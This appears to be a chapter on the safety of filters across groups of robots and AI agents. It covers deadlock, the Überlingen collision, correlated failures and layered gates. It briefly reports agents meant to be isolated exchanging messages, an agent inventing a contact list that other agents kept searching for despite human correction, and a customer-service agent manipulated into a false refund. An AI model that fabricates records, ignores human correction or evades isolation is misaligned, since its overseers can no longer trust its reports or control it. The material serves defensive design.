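To keep the example simple, assume that the robots can change speed immediately:

| Distance between the robots | Highest permitted speed | Effect on the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.5 m/s | Passes unchanged |
| 3 m | 1 m/s | Passes unchanged |
| 2 m | 0.5 m/s | Halves the speed |
| 1.2 m | 0.1 m/s | Slows the robot to a crawl |
| 1 m | 0 m/s | Stops the robot |

The robots end up about a metre apart, and both planners still propose driving forward. The constraint limits only how fast they approach each other, so either robot could move sideways. But the filter selects the permitted motion closest to the proposal. Driving straight ahead involves no sideways motion, so the closest permitted motion is to stop.

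Researchers who use barrier functions for groups of robots call this a deadlock. In an open space it rarely lasts, because robots that are slightly out of line usually slide past each other. In an aisle too narrow for two, one robot has to reverse. Reversing changes the proposal more than standing still does, so neither filter will output it. The safety proof remains valid, since the robots never come closer than 1 metre.

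A rule that makes one robot give way would solve the problem if both robots used it. If each instead reverses whenever it is blocked and then tries again, they may advance and retreat together indefinitely, much as a single robot in Winfield's experiments dithered between two "humans".

Software agents can block each other even when each agent's filter enforces a reasonable rule. Suppose a purchasing agent's filter holds every order until the finance agent has set aside the money, while the finance agent's filter stops it from setting money aside without an order number. Together, these rules prevent the company from buying anything.

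### The Überlingen collision

Two aircraft on a collision course cannot stop and wait, so their avoidance manoeuvres must be compatible. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges messages between the aircraft so that it advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS advises crews and does not override them, so it is not a decision filter. But its designers faced a similar problem, because each aircraft's manoeuvre is safe only in combination with the other's.

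On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger aircraft approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs what happened. The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend, but TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, issued a command to climb. One crew member pointed out the TCAS command, another replied that the controller was "guiding us down", and they continued to descend. The Boeing's TCAS issued a command to descend, and its crew obeyed. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a page from the US aviation regulator, records that all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died.

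The controller and TCAS had different plans for separating the aircraft:

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev descends** | The controller's plan | What happened: both descend |
| **Tupolev climbs** | Also separates them | The TCAS plan |

Each crew obeyed an instruction from a system meant to prevent collisions, but the instructions came from different plans. Either plan would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that international rules on how pilots should respond to TCAS were ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently. The investigators criticised the Swiss air traffic service most widely. The service accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly,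 so the accident was not purely a case of sound components combining badly.

TCAS itself also had a weakness. It could reverse its advice if the first manoeuvre was not working. But EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots from Europe's air traffic organisation, explains that version 7.0 would not do so while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. Aircraft can easily stay that close when one crew follows advice to descend and the other aircraft descends too. EUROCONTROL lists the flaw as a contributing factor both at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu in Japan. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) attributes the old logic to assumptions and engineering judgements that engineers had to reconsider after experience in service.

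Version 7.1 checks whether aircraft are following their advice and allows reversals within 100 feet (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). A separate article, *TCAS II version 7.1*, adds that the reversal goes to the aircraft that has been obeying. At Überlingen, this would have meant telling the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev continued down. A filter could likewise detect when another agent does not behave as expected, then change the actions of the agent it can still control.

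These failures were rare, but FlightGlobal reports eight others in Europe over five years, and in each the aircraft avoided a collision only by chance. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, reports as many as seven cases discovered in a single year. The correction was also slow to reach aircraft. A European proposal described by FlightGlobal would have given airlines until December 2015, more than 13 years after Überlingen, to install it in existing aircraft.

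### One flaw in many filters

Suppose a company runs 20 delivery robots, and each robot's filter fails on 1% of days. The expected number of failures is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a day, whether or not the filters share a design. Adding up the risk of each robot separately, with the arithmetic used earlier for a single system, therefore cannot distinguish between these two cases:

| | Failures are independent | One shared flaw causes every failure |
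|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 18.2% | 1% |
| Chance of two or more | 1.7% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1% |

With the shared design, all 20 filters would fail together on three or four days a year. If the staff can deal with up to five failures a day, the shared design would exceed that limit on each of those days, while independent filters would exceed it about once in 80,000 years. The shared design would still look much safer if the company counted only days with at least one failure.

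Most real groups fall between these extremes. If the failures of any two robots have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures a day is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

where *n* is the number of robots and *p* is each one's chance of failing. For 20 robots, a correlation of only 0.1 nearly triples the variance. In a larger group, the same correlation has a bigger effect.

All 20 filters might share a flaw because they use the same table of stopping distances, which engineers measured on a dry floor. On the first wet day, every filter would allow too little room to stop. Tests on dry floors would not reveal this however many robots took part, so 20 robots that each complete 150 dry shifts do not provide 3,000 independent tests. Installing an update on two robots first helps if a flaw appears quickly, but this flaw could reach all 20 robots before the floor gets wet.

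Many filters can also wrongly block actions at the same time. If every filter denies payments when it cannot reach the company's policy server, an outage of that server stops every payment. Refusing by default is sensible for a single payment, but it could do serious harm if a hospital's agents can no longer order anything.

Different models can make the same mistakes, just as an agent and its own filter can. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance if the questions were multiple-choice, and answering test questions differs from judging actions. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that filters from two developers fail independently.

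Agents that respond to the same information can also act in unison, even when their filters have no faults. In an example from Reid and colleagues, consumers' agents all switch to an energy company that cuts its price slightly. The sudden demand leads the company to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next company, and the cycle repeats. A filter that checks whether its customer is getting a good deal would allow every switch. Reid and colleagues compare this with the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped temporarily wipe about $1 trillion off US share values.

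### Assumptions about other agents

A filter may also depend on an unwritten assumption about other agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had been exchanging messages.

An agent can get around its own limits by sending messages to other agents, even if every filter follows its rules. Suppose a customer-service agent may not issue refunds but may send messages to the accounts agent, which can issue refunds of up to €500. A customer persuades the first agent to request a refund that the company does not owe. Neither agent's filter checks whether the customer is entitled to the money. The first passes the request because it is only a message, and the second passes the refund because the request came from inside the company.

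In computer science, a "confused deputy" is an agent that is misled into using its authority for someone else. Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking authority at every privileged action and giving an agent less authority than the one that delegated the task to it.

An agent's authority can also change while it is working. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent negotiates for server hardware over several days. Partway through, the buyer notices a mistake and lowers the spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller's agent relies on the buyer's agent having the authority to make the deal, and once the seller has acted on the deal, the buyer cannot undo it alone.

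False information can spread without anyone breaking a rule. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a chat and files. In 2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When the agent asked another agent to look up the list, the second agent created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the list. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

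A filter would have had little reason to block the creation of an empty file. Using agents from different developers did not stop the error from spreading either. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, so other agents can tell a placeholder from a real record.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) proposes a check that traces every instruction between agents back to a verified person. This would probably have stopped the refund if the accounts agent had accepted only requests approved by an authorised employee. It would help less with the contact list, because an agent given a legitimate task by a verified person can still pass on a false fact.

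### Several gates on one action

Interactions between filters can cause trouble even with only one agent. Schneider showed that monitors that can only halt a program enforce all their rules when they run together. This may no longer hold when a filter can amend an action, because the amended action may break a rule that another filter has already checked. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, studies this problem in an agent that reorders stock. Three gates check each order:

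- The authority gate checks whether the agent may place an order of this value.
- The resource gate checks whether the order fits the money and carbon budgets, and can reduce the quantity to make it fit.
- The evidence gate checks the data behind the order, and can replace a faulty record with a trusted one.

Suppose the agent may spend up to €5,000 on an order, and it orders 2,000 units at a recorded price of €2 each. The authority gate approves the €4,000 order. Meanwhile, the evidence gate finds that the recorded price is out of date and corrects it to €3. The order now costs €6,000, which is over the limit, but the authority gate has already approved it. Besanson's solution is to make corrections first, recalculate everything that depends on them, and then run every gate again on the final order.

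The order of the corrections can matter too. Suppose the remaining budget is €4,500:

| Order of corrections | First step | Second step | Final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, then quantity | The cost rises to €6,000 | The quantity falls to 1,500 | €4,500, within budget |
| Quantity, then price | €4,000 fits, so nothing changes | The cost rises to €6,000 | €6,000, over budget |

If every gate runs again at the end, the second sequence leads to a veto instead of an overspend. The company stays within its budget but gets no stock, although it could have bought 1,500 units. Besanson tried both sequences on 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets, and the results differed in 86. The combinations came from a designed grid, so this does not show how often the problem would occur in a real company.

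Two corrections can also undo each other. If one gate rounds orders up to full boxes of 100 and another reduces them to 1,450 units to fit the budget, the order switches between 1,500 and 1,450 forever. Besanson proves that the two corrections in the study eventually stop, but doesn't prove this for arbitrary combinations of gates.

Combining the gates' verdicts into an overall score can also let a vetoed order through. Suppose three gates each score an order from 0 to 1, with 0 meaning a veto, and the system adds the scores. Two perfect scores can outweigh a veto if the order needs a total of at least 2, but not if it needs 2.5. In general, a weighted total blocks every vetoed order only if the threshold is higher than any total the other gates can reach, whichever gate vetoes.

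Gates that store information can pass errors on to later decisions. If no gate checks for a particular kind of pricing error, the evidence gate may save a wrong price as a trusted record and later use it to "correct" a right one. Two countermeasures in Besanson's experiment reduced this risk but did not eliminate it. Adding gates does not help with errors that none of them checks for.

Besanson ran these tests on simulated orders without a language model, so they demonstrate the mechanisms but not how often they occur. The proof assumes that nothing relevant changes between the final check and the action, and it does not cover agents that act at the same time. If another agent spends from the budget just after the final check, an order that passed every gate can still overspend.

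### What an assurance case for the group has to add

The assurance case for a single agent usually has a conditional form: if assumption *A*ᵢ holds, the filter keeps agent *i* within its guarantee *G*ᵢ. A collection of these cases does not establish that the assumptions hold or that the guarantees are enough to protect the group. The case for the group therefore has to establish two further claims:

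1. The other agents' guarantees, together with known facts about the environment, ensure that each *A*ᵢ holds.
2. *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of acceptable outcomes for the whole group.

The refund fails the first test because the accounts agent assumes someone has checked the request, and no other agent guarantees this. The ten agents with a budget of 100 fail the second test because each can meet its guarantee to spend no more than 20 while the group spends 200. If the assumptions depend on each other in a circle, engineers have to check them together, as in the certified contracts for shields.

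Bensalem and colleagues offer a template for the first claim by dividing the checks on a single agent into three layers, each using information that becomes available at a different time. In their example, a carer asks a robot to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the carer's instructions and the rules about rest periods. The second checks the current situation and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements and stops it if a resident enters the corridor. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

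The same idea can give a minimum probability that all the agents keep their contracts. If agent *i* keeps its contract with probability *p*ᵢ, then, however their failures are related,

P(all keep their contracts) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)].

For 20 agents that are each 99% reliable, this gives at least 80%. For 100 agents, it gives 0, which provides no assurance. The true figure for 100 agents would be about 37% if failures were independent and 99% if all the agents always failed together. Engineers therefore need evidence about how failures are related as well as how often each agent fails.

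Another of Bensalem and colleagues' formulas is meant to improve this minimum by adding back the probability of each pair of layers failing together. As printed, it can give a minimum that is too high. If a single fault disables all three layers in 10% of tasks, the system is safe in 90% of tasks, but the formula gives a minimum of 100%. Engineers should not use it where the layers share a language model, because a single fault could then disable them all.

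The proposal is a position paper and covers only single agents. Bensalem and colleagues say that extending it to several agents is their highest priority once they have solved the remaining single-agent problems. They also note that engineers must remeasure the probabilities whenever the underlying model changes. In a group, one agent's update could therefore weaken the evidence for every agent that relies on it.

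A contract between agents also has to define its terms. Reid and colleagues note that two organisations can give the same data field, such as "deadline" or "authorised", different meanings. One company's agent may treat a deadline as the date of dispatch, and the other's may treat it as the date of delivery. The field would be completed correctly and pass both filters, but the goods could still arrive late.

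The group's case also needs claims about shared state and totals, and someone has to be responsible for each of them. For the purchasing agents, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| All orders together stay within the budget | Design of the ledger, and tests with many simultaneous orders | Head of finance |
| The accounts agent pays only authorised requests | Signed records of who asked for what, and tests with false requests | Accounts manager |
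| Everyone uses the same current list of suppliers | Version checks before each order, and tests with an outdated list | Head of purchasing |
| No order waits indefinitely for another agent | A search for circular waits, and an alarm after one hour | Operations manager |

Naming an owner for each agent would not cover the first or last claim, because neither depends on one agent. Reid and colleagues explain that some harms come from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step. They recommend assigning responsibility in advance instead of relying on an investigation to identify one cause. An owner also needs the power to act. A head of finance who cannot pause other departments' agents cannot keep the group within its budget.

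Engineers must also test the agents together, because testing them one at a time cannot reveal a deadlock or an overspend. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents in a controlled environment, then adding more and deliberately introducing faults such as late replies and contradictory data. The number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of agents, and the same starting conditions can lead to different results. Passing the tests therefore supports the group's case but cannot replace the argument that the contracts fit together.

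### A filter over the whole group

One remedy is to add a filter that checks the agents' joint actions. It could reject the order that takes spending over 100, make one robot reverse out of the aisle, or detect that three orders belong to the same server. A group filter worked well in Mehmood and colleagues' simulation of 15 aircraft, which crossed the circle in a pattern that resembled a roundabout, although nobody had programmed one. But the filter had a model of every aircraft and controlled all of them.

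Businesses often lack that visibility. A business that runs every agent in a system can collect their proposals in one place. When agents from several businesses trade in a marketplace, each business can inspect only its own. The marketplace operator could check all the bids and payments, but not the instructions or private data behind them. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants agree to share incident reports and enough data to reveal patterns across the group, such as matching price rises. Businesses may prefer to keep this information from competitors.

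Checking joint actions also takes time. If 20 agents each propose ten actions a second, a group filter that checks one action at a time has 5 milliseconds for each. A simple program that looks up a balance could manage this, but a language model that needed a second for each check would have to run 200 checks at once. Those checks could not use one another's verdicts, so ten of them might again approve spending from the same balance.

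When there is a delay, Mehmood and colleagues' filter falls back on its stored safe plan. For fast aircraft that cannot stop, they suggest flying in circles that do not cross, which would give people time to intervene. Delay can help in markets, where Reid and colleagues recommend a compulsory wait between a decision and the transaction to slow the feedback that can cause a crash.

The group filter also becomes a single point of failure. A flaw in it affects every agent, and an outage may stop the whole group. Local filters can take over during an outage, but only if their limits account for what the group has already spent. If the shared ledger fails after the agents have spent 60 of the 100, letting each of the ten agents spend another 10 would allow a total of 160. A safer design reserves a small amount for each agent at the start, perhaps 2, and deducts all 20 from the shared balance.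 The agents can then spend their reserves during an outage without exceeding the budget, though some of the money may go unused.

Many groups would probably do best with a group filter that checks only what local filters cannot, such as totals and shared resources, which keeps it small enough to analyse thoroughly. Reid and colleagues also recommend automatic circuit breakers that slow the agents down and then pause them as use of a shared resource passes successive thresholds. They advise keeping the thresholds secret so that agents do not learn to stay just below them.

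On the open internet, an organisation may not know which other agents its agent will meet, and nobody has the authority to pause them all. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. They describe two options, the more reliable of which is to give the organisation's own agent a narrow task and few powers. This limits the harm that agent can contribute to, but it doesn't restrict the other agents.
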